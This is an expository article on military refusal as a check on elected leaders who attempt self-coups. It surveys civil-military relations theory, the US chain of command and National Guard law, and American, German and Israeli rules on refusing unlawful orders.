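# Military Refusal and Civil-Military Relations as a Democratic Safeguard

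## How an army can check the government it serves

Civil-military relations is the study of how a country's armed forces, civilian government and public deal with one another. Scholars have mostly worried that soldiers might seize power from the civilians who command them. Military refusal concerns the opposite danger, that an elected leader might break the constitution. Such a leader usually needs soldiers to help, or at least to stand aside, and officers and troops have sometimes refused. Scholars and officers disagree about how far a democracy can rely on such refusals, and about the risks of having an army that chooses which orders to obey.

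Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, set out the older worry in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996): a state needs an army strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize, and these requirements are in tension. In a passage quoted in Blankshain's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (2020), Feaver argues that an army must be able to force its will on enemies, and that it can often use the same ability against the community that created it. The obvious danger is a coup, but Feaver also describes less obvious ones, including an army that resists civilian direction to pursue its own interests. From the outside, a principled refusal can look much like this kind of resistance.

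Democracies therefore demand obedience. Civilian control is the rule that elected civilians, not officers, decide policy and the use of force. Theorists differ on whether professional ethics or monitoring and punishment does more to secure it. Eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022), that civilians have "the right to be wrong". Civilians may insist on a policy despite warnings, and officers must carry out legal orders even when they doubt their wisdom. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, treats this as the principal norm of civil-military relations in a democracy, and concedes that it strains military professionalism.

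An obedient army can serve a leader who threatens democracy. Scholars of civil-military relations usually ask how civilians keep soldiers out of politics. Lee (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democratic Backsliding*, proposes asking instead what leads soldiers to support the existing form of government. Lee reasons that any army capable of overthrowing the state is at least complicit when somebody else changes the regime. This is a strong claim because it holds officers responsible for standing aside. It fits the American case fairly well, since officers there swear their oath to the Constitution and not to any individual leader.

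### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

A military coup is an illegal seizure of power by the armed forces or part of them, as when Chile's army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973. A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a leader in office to keep or extend power, for example by closing the legislature or voiding an election. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, carried one out in 1992. In democratic backsliding, an elected government gradually weakens democratic institutions over years and often several elections.

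Military coups have ended more democracies than elected incumbents have. In Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?*, the political scientist Sharan Grewal reports that coups caused over 61% of democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. That matches Svolik's count in *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014). Of the 90 breakdowns he found in those years, 55 were coups and 27 were "executive takeovers", his term for any subversion of democracy by an elected incumbent, including self-coups and backsliding.

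The balance has since shifted. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik, 2019) counted the countries that the monitoring group Freedom House had downgraded from Free or Partly Free between 1973 and 2018. Before the 1990s, executive takeovers were only slightly more common than coups, but since the 2000s they have made up four of every five breakdowns. This count and the earlier one measure different things, so they should not be read as a single trend. However, *Backsliding* (2021), a comparative study of elected rulers who weaken the checks on their own power, also describes the threat as coming increasingly from governments and less from coups.

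Coups also become less likely as a democracy ages. Svolik (2014) estimates that a new democracy has about a 1 in 33 chance each year of breaking down through a coup, and that this falls to about 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. The risk of an executive takeover shows no such decline, so a democracy's age gives its citizens no similar reason to worry less about their president.

Coups still happen. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026. Self-coups are rarer. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 verified cases from 1950 to 2022.

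Military refusal can check a self-coup, which is abrupt and illegal, but it can do little against gradual backsliding. Backsliding usually proceeds through statutes, court appointments and constitutional amendments, and each step, taken alone, rarely violates democratic principle openly. A general who dislikes a law that packs the courts has received no order to refuse, and would be meddling in politics if he tried to stop it. In a self-coup, however, someone has to physically close parliament. Louis-Napoleon in France in 1851, Fujimori in Peru in 1992 and Kais Saied in Tunisia in 2021 all used the army to shut the legislature, to repress the opposition, or both.

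Refusal here means openly declining to carry out an order. Dissent is broader and includes any act by which soldiers oppose a decision, from private advice to refusal. Most dissent stops well short of refusal.

### The path of one order

Suppose an elected president decides to close the legislature and tells the defence minister to have the army do it. The minister can decline to pass the order on, resign, or warn the legislators. The president can replace a reluctant minister with a willing one, but that takes time, and in those hours the legislature may meet or a court may rule.

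If the minister complies, the order reaches the senior commanders. They can ask what it means and what law permits it, point out its likely consequences, and propose alternatives. The former secretaries and chairmen who wrote in War on the Rocks say such questions support civilian control, and they hold senior civilian and military leaders responsible for ensuring that any presidential order is legal. Commanders also have less open methods. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, describes officers who frame the options to suit themselves, predict nasty consequences, leak, appeal to friends in Congress, or carry out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. Kohn was writing about ordinary American policy fights, and he described this behavior as a problem. Officers could use these methods to stall a lawful budget cut as well as a self-coup.

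The staff and the lawyers are the next check. Planners have to turn an order like "close the legislature" into an operation by deciding which unit goes, at what hour, with what ammunition, and what the soldiers do with a member who will not leave her seat. Each decision gives them a chance to slow things down or to record that the plan is illegal. In the normal American process, several offices review a proposed order for its legality and likely effect. The lawyers only advise, so a determined leader can ignore them. A leader in a hurry may skip this stage and rely on a few trusted officers, which makes secrecy and haste useful to anyone attempting a self-coup.

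Finally, the troops themselves can disobey. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), a study of armies facing mass unrest under authoritarian governments, sorts soldiers' responses into the three in its title. Loyal soldiers carry out the order, while those who resist fight for the other side. Soldiers who exit stay in barracks or go abroad, and an article for the Belfer Center on the same research adds those who deploy but then hold their fire. These cases are uprisings against autocrats, where there is often a challenger to join. Exit seems the likelier form of disobedience when soldiers are sent to a democratic parliament, where they might arrive but not force their way past someone blocking the door.

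A refusal near the top can stop an order for everyone below, at least until the president finds a way around it. When a private or a company refuses, the order stops only for them, and the president can replace one company with another. No president chooses every captain and sergeant, but the top posts are few and the president usually fills them, so the president has the most opportunity to remove the check where it is strongest.

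Courts and legislators can also influence whether the military refuses an order. The letter's signatories argue that a ruling that an order is illegal is decisive in the American system, because the armed forces are then obliged to refuse it. Military refusal offers little protection against one kind of self-coup. If the president closes parliament with police or armed supporters and asks the army only to stay in barracks, soldiers have no order to refuse, and they would have to act without orders to stop him.

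### Who commands American forces

The US chain of command for operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who each direct forces from several services in one region or for one kind of mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in September 2026, describes a separate chain for troops outside those commands, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The president appoints all of these secretaries and commanders, and the Senate confirms them. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, the operational chain applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so the president has some legal room to bypass a defense secretary who resists an order.

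The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is not in the chain of command. He is the principal military adviser to the president and the defence secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Chairman* section, he outranks every other officer but "may not exercise military command" over the other chiefs or any of the armed forces. The president may send orders through him, and the secretary may ask him to oversee the combatant commands, but neither arrangement lets him issue orders of his own.

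After the Second World War, President Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, but some feared that integrating them would create a military powerful enough to threaten civilian control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a body of senior officers who would advise but not command. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 clarified the lines of authority around them. A chairman who thinks an order is unconstitutional can therefore argue against it, warn the secretary of defense and press for legal review, but he cannot forbid a combatant commander to move, and he has no troops to send to protect Congress.

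Congress and the courts share civilian control of the military with the president. Congress raises and funds the forces, confirms officers' promotions and can compel testimony, and judges can strike down orders. When the branches disagree, officers may have to work out which one to obey.

Since 1916, members of the National Guard, the state-based reserve, have sworn to obey both the president and their state's governor. Since 1933, anyone who joins a state's Guard also joins a federal reserve force. Whether the president or the governor is in command depends on the legal status of the duty. Knight (2026), in *Joint Session Testimony*, explained the main statuses to Vermont's legislators and cautioned that the full system has nearly thirty variations.

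| Duty status | Who commands | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government |

Federalization, in which the president takes command of a state's Guard, moves troops into the last row. The governor then has no say over them. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Guard members lose their state status while on federal duty. The case began after two governors refused to let their units train abroad and Congress, in 1986, took away most of governors' power to object. Minnesota's governor sued and lost because Congress had granted the veto and could withdraw it. The justices compared a Guard member to someone who keeps three hats in the closet (civilian, state militia and army) and wears only one at a time.

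A governor can thus restrain a president, but only while the Guard is under state control, and Congress has passed several laws that let the president put it under federal control. One of them allows a call-up without the governor's consent during a declared national emergency. Knight told the legislators that the federal government had used this law to mobilize Vermont's 158th Fighter Wing. The Guard force closest to Congress, in Washington, DC, has no governor and reports to the president, according to USAFacts' *What is the National Guard and what does it do?*

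### Two ways for soldiers to get it wrong

An army can err by obeying an order that ends democracy or by refusing an order that the elected government had the right to give. People who fear one of these errors tend to recommend habits that make the other more likely. Officers trained to obey without question may follow an order to storm parliament. If they are instead trained to judge each order by its effect on democracy, policies such as an unpopular withdrawal or a deep budget cut start to need the approval of unelected generals.

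The legal test for orders settles the clear cases, but Egypt in 2012 and 2013 shows how unclear the others can be. Mohamed Morsi won the country's first competitive presidential election, then gave himself broad powers by decree and replaced key generals, judges and prosecutors. In July 2013, amid large protests, the army removed him in a coup that also ended Egypt's democracy. Svolik observes that nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed another fair election.

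Some statistical evidence suggests that the risk of a coup trades off against the risk of a takeover by an elected leader. Grewal's data for Brookings cover 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010. Where the old dictator had spent lavishly on the army, the new democracy had about a 40% chance of falling to a coup within ten years, against less than 10% where he had kept the army weakest. But takeovers by elected leaders were about three times more likely in the countries with weak armies. Grewal argues that soldiers long kept away from politics are easier for a president to win over and slower to challenge him. These are correlations, and the countries with favored armies differ from those with neglected ones in many other ways. Tunisia fits the pattern closely, though. Its army, marginalized for decades, supported the democratic transition after 2011, and ten years later helped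 the elected president shut the parliament.

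## Theories of civilian control and the room they leave for refusal

The best-known theories of civilian control explain how a legitimate government can keep its army obedient. They deal much less with what officers should do when the government itself attacks the constitution. Each theory still has implications for that case because it rests on assumptions about why soldiers obey and whom they ultimately serve.

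### Huntington's bargain

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, wrote *The Soldier and the State* (1957) when the United States was keeping a large army in peacetime, which it had rarely done before. He distinguished two ways of keeping an army obedient. Under subjective control, civilians tie the army to a political group, such as a party or a social class, and rely on shared loyalties. But political groups then compete for control of the army. Under objective control, civilians let officers run military affairs, and in return officers stay out of politics and serve whichever government lawfully holds power. Huntington preferred objective control because he thought it made an army more capable and less dangerous.

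Feaver and Kohn describe this bargain in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article in a National Defense University reader for senior officers. Civilians decide whom to fight, when, and with what budget, and officers decide how. American military schools still teach this as the normal theory, and many officers therefore assume it is the approved one.

Huntington expected officers to obey in all but the most extreme cases, even when they considered a policy foolish or ruinous. He criticized the German officers who joined the resistance to Hitler for forgetting that soldiers do not decide questions of war and peace. If an order was grossly immoral, such as one to exterminate an occupied people, he thought an officer's duty as a soldier to obey conflicted with his duty as a man to disobey.

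Huntington gave officers more room to refuse illegal orders. If a civilian leader knows that an order is illegal, the officer may refuse it. If the leader insists that it is legal and the officer disagrees, the courts should settle the matter, and their ruling binds the officer. If no court can rule in time, or the courts' own legitimacy is in doubt, the officer must study the law and decide, while giving considerable weight to the civilian's view. Huntington added that when two governments each claim the army's obedience, officers cannot avoid a political judgment about which to support.

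A self-coup can easily produce these last two situations. Presidents who close a legislature usually claim some emergency power, so the order comes with a legal argument. The president may also have suspended the courts, and the legislators may be meeting elsewhere and claiming to be the lawful authority. The theorist most closely associated with military obedience thus leaves officers to make a political choice when refusal matters most. He gives them little help in making it, because he recommends that they avoid politics throughout their careers.

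A president can also break the bargain by promoting officers for party loyalty or using troops against political opponents. In Huntington's terms, this replaces objective control with subjective control. Huntington regarded the change as harmful, but he gave officers no right to resist it as long as the individual orders were lawful.

### Officers who share society's values

Morris Janowitz, an American sociologist, offered a different account in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). Drawing on data about 760 generals and admirals, a survey of 576 officers at the Pentagon, and more than a hundred interviews, he found that military and civilian life were growing more alike. Commanders relied less on strict discipline and more on persuasion, officers did more technical work, and the services recruited from a wider range of families. Janowitz thought officers would accept civilian control partly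 out of respect for law and tradition, and partly because they shared the values of the society they served. He did not think civilians could isolate such an army from politics, which is what Huntington wanted.

Janowitz's theory gives a stronger reason to expect refusal. An officer who values elections as other citizens do may find an order to void one repugnant, whatever the legal argument for it. However, the check is only as strong as society's commitment to democracy. If half the country supports the president's seizure of power, an officer corps that resembles the country may be just as divided. The theory also gives officers no way to tell which of society's values should prevail when citizens disagree.

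Feaver, in his 1996 article, found neither theory attractive after the Cold War and objected to how heavily both relied on professionalism. One problem is circularity. If a professional officer is by definition obedient, professionalism cannot explain obedience, and any general who disobeys is by definition unprofessional.

### Monitoring and punishment

Feaver's own theory, in *Armed Servants* (2003), relies less on officers' good character. It treats civilians as a principal who hires an agent, the military, to do a job. Economists use the same idea to study employers and employees. The employer cannot watch everything the employee does, and the employee may have different preferences. Unlike most employees, soldiers also have weapons.

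Civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military, knowing that inspections, reports and questions take time and attention. Officers then choose whether to "work", which means doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or to "shirk", which means following their own preferences instead. An officer might shirk by exaggerating the cost of an option or carrying out a decision slowly, so even a very hard-working general can be shirking in this sense. If civilians discover this, they decide whether to punish it. Officers anticipate these responses, so their obedience depends partly on what they expect civilians to notice and do.

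An officer in the simplest version of the model shirks when the gain is larger than the expected punishment:

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment if caught × cost of punishment

Suppose a general would gain 3 units of satisfaction from quietly stalling a policy he dislikes. He has a 0.5 chance of being caught and, if caught, a 0.8 chance of being punished, which would lose him 10 units. His expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, which exceeds 3, so he obeys. If the president looks reluctant to discipline a popular general and the chance of punishment falls to 0.5, the expected loss drops to 2.5 and the general stalls. The tipping point is a 0.6 chance of punishment. Civilians could restore obedience by monitoring more closely, by making punishment more likely or more severe, or by persuading the general that the policy is sound, which would lower his gain from stalling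 it.

The same arithmetic may explain why officers often prefer stalling to refusal. A general who refuses openly is certain to be noticed, so with a 0.8 chance of punishment the expected penalty is 8, compared with 4 for stalling. A general who would gain 6 from avoiding the order would therefore stall rather than refuse.

American presidents have responded differently to insubordination. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two cases in which they see little doubt that an officer was insubordinate. Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped block Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but still completed his term.

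### Whose agent is the army?

In a principal-agent model with the president as principal, a general who stalls or openly refuses an order to surround parliament is shirking, just like one who stalls a lawful budget cut. Closer monitoring and more certain punishment would make the general obey, which in the model means better civilian control, even though obeying would end democracy.

Feaver's own account of democracy leaves room for some refusals. *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* (Parsons 2025) quotes a passage from his 1996 article which says that people may choose political agents to act for them without giving up their own privileges. Feaver and Kohn call the electorate "the ultimate principal". The president is then also an agent, who supervises other agents on the voters' behalf. A president who voids an election is shirking, and a general who refuses to help is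 working for the voters. The same conclusion follows if the constitution is taken as the principal.

This repair is right in principle, but voters cannot issue orders between elections, and a constitution cannot watch or punish anyone. Judges, legislators or later governments have to enforce it, and they can do so only if they survive the self-coup. An officer might be certain that the president will punish him for refusing if the self-coup succeeds, and that the courts will punish him equally severely for helping if it fails. If he cares only about avoiding punishment, he will obey when he thinks the chance of success is above one half and refuse when he thinks it is lower. His own values can change that choice, and so can anything that persuades him that the courts and legislature will survive.

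In the United States, officers also answer to Congress. Its committees make top officers promise under oath to give their personal professional opinions when asked, and Feaver and Kohn describe this testimony as the constitutional path of "resistance" for an officer who doubts a policy. Huntington thought such divided authority weakened civilian control because officers could play one branch against the other. That is a real problem in ordinary budget fights, but in a self-coup, divided authority means that an officer who refuses the president can still be obeying an elected body.

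### The right to be wrong

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, challenged a different part of Huntington's theory, the promise that officers would have a protected area of expertise. In *Supreme Command* (2002) he studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, wartime leaders who all questioned their generals closely and intervened in military matters. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue". Both sides speak bluntly and the officer has a duty to argue, but the civilian may ask about anything, including tactics, and has the last word.

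Feaver and Kohn, who also describe policymaking as an unequal dialogue, say that obedience does not require officers to carry out a civilian's slightest whim at once, and that officers should raise awkward questions and objections before a decision. This duty can slow a self-coup in its planning stage. However, a president planning a self-coup can exploit Cohen's argument that civilians may ask about any detail, using it to find out which colonel commands the troops nearest the legislature.

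Feaver and Kohn base civilians' final authority on elections and the law. Civilians may have worse judgment than their generals, but voters chose them and can remove them, so they have, in Feaver's phrase, a "right to be wrong." Feaver and Kohn accept disobedience only when an order is illegal. Because personal moral standards differ, they reject the view, which they attribute to several former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, that officers may also disobey orders they find immoral or unethical. They also oppose resignation in protest by the most senior commanders. They argue that if officers began threatening to resign, presidents would choose generals for their pliability.

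The argument that civilians have a right to be wrong is persuasive for unwise policies, even disastrous ones, because voters can correct the mistake at the next election. A president who cancels that election removes the correction that the right depends on, so it is hard to see how the right could cover the cancellation. Such an order would usually also be illegal, in which case Feaver and Kohn would let officers refuse it. Their rule is less helpful when a president weakens the next election by lawful steps.

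In 2025, Feaver wrote that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" in his 1996 article. He had learned the importance of norms from thirty years of American experience, and he urged scholars to strengthen those that build trust between civilians and officers. His emphasis had shifted significantly, since he had earlier modeled obedience as a response to monitoring and punishment. Norms give less protection against a president who does not share them.

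People also disagree about what the American norms are. Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law*, gives the example of a president who relieves a field commander for stalling or openly disagreeing. A member of the public who reads about the firing has no objective grounds for deciding whether it reflects healthy or unhealthy civil-military relations. If the norms are this unclear, a president can remove a general who obstructed a self-coup and present it as ordinary discipline.

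### Where threats come from

For the political scientist Michael Desch, theories about leaders, professionalism and institutions leave out what shapes all of these. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, argues that civilian control depends mainly on whether a country's threats come from abroad or from within:

| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **High internal threat** | Poor control | Worst control |
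| **Low internal threat** | Good control | Mixed control |

Desch argues that a foreign enemy tends to unite civilians, bring leaders with security experience to power and keep officers focused on external threats. When the threat is domestic, civilian factions compete for the army's support and try to impose subjective control. When foreign and domestic threats are both high or both low, he gives more weight to military doctrine, because an army that trains for domestic missions is harder to keep out of politics.

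Desch's predictions also depend on whom the internal threat endangers. If people in society threaten both the army and the government, he expects a civilian dictatorship with army support, as in Fujimori's Peru. If the government threatens the army and society, the likely result is a coup that installs different civilians, as in France in 1958. If both government and society threaten the army, he expects military rule, as in Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Desch adds that perceived threats can matter as much as real ones. A president who convinces officers that the opposition endangers them therefore improves his chances of getting their help.

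Desch measures civilian control by who prevails when civilians and officers disagree. He prefers this to counting coups because a country can have poor civil-military relations without any risk of a coup. His test is a clear and useful measure of obedience, but it fails as a measure of democratic health in a self-coup. If the army willingly helps the president close the legislature, there is no disagreement to count, but if the army refuses and the president gives up, civilian control is weaker by this measure.

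Desch recognizes that disobedience can be right, as when Charles de Gaulle broke with the Vichy government in 1940, but he writes that de Gaulle's choice set an unfortunate precedent for later French civil-military relations. A refusal that saves a democracy could also set a bad precedent, because officers who learn that they were right to disobey once may be more willing to do it again over something less serious.

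### When the government is the danger

Older theories describe officers pushing their way into politics. Harig and Ruffa (2021), in *Knocking on the barracks' door*, point out that governments also pull soldiers in, and that civilian control often allows them to do so. An army that ignored civilians would be of little use to a president who wanted soldiers for his own political purposes.

Lee argues that scholars have studied coups and the measures leaders take to prevent them, but have paid relatively little attention to how armies help or block other changes of regime. None of the leading explanations of democratic backsliding examines the army's role. Scholars either ignore it or assume that the army sides with the ruling party. Lee regards recent events in Brazil, South Korea, Turkey and the United States as a challenge to that assumption. Where officers swear loyalty to a constitution,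 she argues, an account of democratic erosion is incomplete unless it explains how the leader won over the army or got around it. Lee is proposing a research agenda and does not settle what officers ought to do.

*Military Politics*, a recent collection on the subject, contains a similar complaint from inside the field, that scholars have given soldiers too little guidance on some problems. Its introduction calls one of these problems "principal breach."

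 The example in *Military Politics* comes from Washington.

In *An "Unprincipled Principal"*, the philosopher Pauline Shanks Kaurin (2021) uses the language of agency theory to ask what happens when civilian leaders lack the moral values needed to lead the civil-military relationship. Agency theorists worry mostly about a dishonest agent, and their remedies are monitoring and punishment. These remedies do nothing about a dishonest principal, because the principal controls both.

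Parsons, a philosopher who was teaching at West Point when he wrote his essay, takes a more radical position. He argues that, besides guarding against the dangers Feaver described, a democracy must keep civilian leaders from using the army against the community. The more completely soldiers obey, the easier this becomes, so civilian control cannot solve the whole problem. He concludes that officers may have to resist even lawful orders in extraordinary cases, such as when a president uses troops to attack protesters or election officials. An officer who does so should act from professional duty, not personal politics, and accept the legal punishment.

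Harig (2026), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Prevention of Democratic Backsliding*, agrees that military leaders may sometimes have to contest lawful decisions that threaten democracy, but he warns against general rules for disobedience. Drawing on cases from the Americas, he argues that officers' behavior depends on how they understand the military's role. A rule requiring officers to defend democracy could therefore produce restraint in one army and a coup in another that already sees itself as the nation's guardian. This makes Harig's caution more convincing than a universal duty to resist, though it gives an individual officer little guidance.

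Saideman (2025) argues in *Can Militaries Save Us From Democratic Backsliding* that armies cannot actively reverse backsliding, but can try not to be complicit in it or speed it up.

### The case for strict obedience

Kori Schake, a defense scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, replied directly to Parsons in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations* (2025). She argues that almost nobody in the American military is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy. In her view, soldiers who believe they know better than elected leaders what society needs are on the way to praetorianism, in which the army decides political outcomes. She argues that the remedy for a harmful lawful order is for Congress or the courts to make it unlawful.

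Jason Smith, a professor at the National War College, adds in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination* (2025) that Parsons offers no principle to limit when officers may refuse orders. He asks whether generals should have refused to invade Iraq because preemptive war conflicted with their reading of the Constitution, and what an officer should do if the Supreme Court later upholds the order he resisted. He cites Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2006 and 2014, where armies claimed to be protecting society or restoring order and then curtailed freedom. These were coups, which Parsons does not recommend, so they are weak evidence against an officer who refuses one order and submits to court-martial, though they are better evidence that officers can sincerely mistake their political preferences for the defense of democracy.

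Smith accepts that officers should resist an order to launch a coup or to shoot unarmed, peaceful protesters. He and Parsons would therefore probably agree that a colonel should refuse a president's order to storm parliament. They disagree about lawful orders that might prepare the way for such abuses, such as a domestic deployment that officers suspect has a political purpose. On these orders, the defenders of obedience have the better argument as long as courts and legislators can still act. A general has no special skill in predicting whether a deployment will end in repression, and a mistaken refusal would take a lawful choice away from voters.

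Their argument weakens once the president stops those other institutions from working. Congress cannot outlaw an order if soldiers are keeping its members out of the building. An essay in Lawfare proposes a narrower duty for officers in this case, which is to protect constitutional institutions without taking their place. That includes protecting Congress's ability to meet and debate, which is more definite for an officer to judge than the health of democracy.

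Schake's own prescription is "inertness," meaning that the military should do nothing when the Constitution is under assault. That would rule out a coup by generals who disapprove of the president. The prescription is less clear for officers who have received an order, because doing nothing when the president tells them to send troops to the legislature is itself a refusal.

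## Which orders a soldier must refuse

Even strict defenders of obedience accept that soldiers should refuse some illegal orders. American law does not list these orders. Most of its rules concern when to punish a soldier for disobeying, and soldiers have to infer from those rules which orders they must refuse, often within minutes.

### Two oaths

American officers and enlisted troops swear different oaths. In the U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers*, officers promise to support and defend the Constitution against "all enemies, foreign and domestic" and to discharge their duties faithfully, but they do not promise to obey anyone. Enlisted troops make the same promise about the Constitution, and under the United States Code's *Enlistment oath* (2019) they also swear to "obey the orders of the President of the United States" and of the officers above them, "according to regulations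 and the Uniform Code of Military Justice," which is the criminal law of the armed forces.

Officers have no more right than sergeants to refuse the president. The enlisted oath ends by limiting obedience to orders given within the law, and courts-martial can punish both officers and enlisted troops for disobedience. The difference between the two oaths has more effect on how officers see their role. Anyone who swears loyalty to a document has to interpret it, and people disagree about whether officers can. James Joyner and Butch Bracknell argue that even the best-educated officers cannot be expected to judge whether a president's actions are constitutional. Marybeth Ulrich and two colleagues reply, in War on the Rocks' *Renewing Democracy Through Oath Education at the Air Force Academy*, that officers could learn to think critically about such orders if the services taught the subject throughout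 their careers. Education would probably help officers understand legal principles, but it would not help them discover whether the emergency described in a presidential proclamation exists.

### Obeying and disobeying under the Uniform Code

Article 90 of the Uniform Code makes it a crime to willfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. A court-martial can impose the death penalty for this in wartime and any lesser punishment in peacetime (United States Code, *Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer*, 2024). An essay in Lawfare explains that the command must be directed specifically to the subordinate. Article 92 covers other disobedience, including violations of general orders and regulations, such as those the secretary of the Army issues.

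These crimes all require a lawful order, so a soldier who disobeys an unlawful one commits none of them. But under the *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2019), the president's rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate." The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal order," such as an order to commit a crime. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), the Navy and Marine Corps' appeals court repeated this rule and added that a lawful order must have a valid military purpose. The military judge decides whether an order was lawful. Under the Manual, a soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy does not excuse disobeying a lawful order.

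Soldiers also have a duty to disobey some orders, but the law enforces it indirectly. An essay for the American Constitution Society (2018) describes a dual obligation to obey lawful orders and disobey manifestly illegal ones. The Uniform Code, as another Lawfare essay points out, does not define an unlawful order or make it a crime to fail to disobey one. But a soldier who kills a prisoner on command has committed murder, and under Rule 916(d) of the Manual, the command does not excuse him if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. This is the test for a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality would be plain to any ordinary soldier.

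*Another must read from Dan Maurer* (2024), a post on a military-justice blog, gives killing unarmed prisoners of war as the standard example of an order a soldier must refuse, since the services teach all their members that it is a crime. The best-known American defendant to argue that he was following orders was Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. According to War on the Rocks, Calley claimed that his captain had told him to "waste them," which the captain denied. A court-martial convicted Calley of murder in 1971. The order would not have excused Calley even if the captain had given it.

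A soldier troubled by an order can therefore begin by asking whether it comes from someone entitled to command him and relates to a military duty. If it does, he asks whether carrying it out would plainly be a crime. If so, he must refuse. If he only suspects the order is illegal, he can ask his superior to clarify it or put it in writing, and he can consult a military lawyer if there is time. If he still has doubts and the superior insists, he may obey, or he may refuse and risk a judge disagreeing with him.

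When an order is not plainly illegal, refusing it is much riskier for a soldier than obeying it. Suppose a captain thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would find such an order unlawful. If he obeys, he will almost certainly escape punishment even if the order was illegal, because he did not know it was and an ordinary soldier would not have known either. If he refuses, he has a one in five chance of being convicted. He also faces months of waiting for trial and probably the end of his career. He usually cannot get a judge to rule in advance. A captain who only wanted to stay out of prison would therefore obey an order he thought was probably illegal.

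### The German and Israeli rules

Germany gives soldiers who refuse orders somewhat more protection. West Germany passed its Soldiers' Act in 1956, while building a new army a decade after the Nazi defeat. Section 11 requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and at once. But a soldier does not count as disobedient if he ignores an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and he must not obey an order that would make him commit a crime. If he obeys and commits the crime, he is guilty only if he recognized it as a crime or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew.

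Section 11 also excuses a soldier who disobeys an order because he wrongly believes that it violates human dignity or has no official purpose, but only if he could not have avoided the mistake and nobody could reasonably have expected him to challenge the order through legal channels first. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court went further and cleared a major who had refused to work on a software project because he feared it would support the Iraq war. The judges relied on his constitutional freedom of conscience, which is not an excuse under the American Manual.

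Israel's rule on refusing orders comes from the trial that followed a 1956 massacre. On October 29 of that year, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens who were returning from work to the village of Kafr Qasim, unaware of a new curfew. Most officers in neighboring villages had the same instructions but let people go home. In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the policemen and rejected their defense that they had followed orders. The court wrote that a warning flies like a black flag above a manifestly unlawful order, and that its illegality is "piercing the eye and revolting the heart." The judges contrasted this with illegality that only legal experts can detect. An Israeli soldier must refuse a black-flag order but is legally expected to obey one whose illegality is less obvious.

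| | Plainly criminal order | Illegal order, but not plainly so | Lawful order that the soldier wrongly thinks illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Must refuse | May refuse, and escapes conviction if the judge agrees | Guilty of disobedience |
| **Germany** | Must refuse | Need not obey if it violates human dignity or has no official purpose; must not obey if it would be a crime | Excused in narrow cases, if the mistake was unavoidable |
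| **Israel** | Must refuse | Must obey | Guilty of disobedience |

The rules in all three countries are clearest about atrocities, and two of them were direct responses to an atrocity. The men who wrote the rules were thinking of soldiers who kill defenseless people, not soldiers who help a president stay in office.

### Three orders

If an officer orders a platoon to fire on peaceful protesters, the soldiers must refuse under the law of all three countries. They can see that the protesters are unarmed and threaten nobody, so they can tell without legal advice that shooting them would be murder. The order becomes harder to judge only if the officer claims to know something the soldiers cannot see, for example that a gunman is hiding in the crowd.

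Suppose the president proclaims that unrest has made it impossible to enforce federal law in a city, and sends soldiers to guard a federal building there. The governor denies the unrest and sues. The statutes on domestic deployment may well favor the governor, but a soldier standing at a door is not committing an obvious crime. The order is therefore presumed lawful, and a soldier who refuses it should expect a conviction if the judge at his court-martial upholds it. If a court strikes down the proclamation a week later, nobody is likely to prosecute the soldiers who stood guard. They would still have to refuse a plainly criminal order on the same mission, such as an order to beat a detainee.

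An order to seize voting machines falls between these two cases, and whether soldiers must refuse it depends partly on when and where they would carry it out. Federal criminal law forbids officers to bring troops to a place where people are voting, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. An officer who knows this should refuse to take machines from a polling station on election day. Suppose instead that the order arrives three weeks later, the machines are in a county warehouse, and the president cites an emergency power and an intelligence report of foreign hacking. The order would probably still be illegal, since the Constitution leaves the running of elections largely to the states and Congress, but a private loading boxes onto a truck could hardly be expected to know that.

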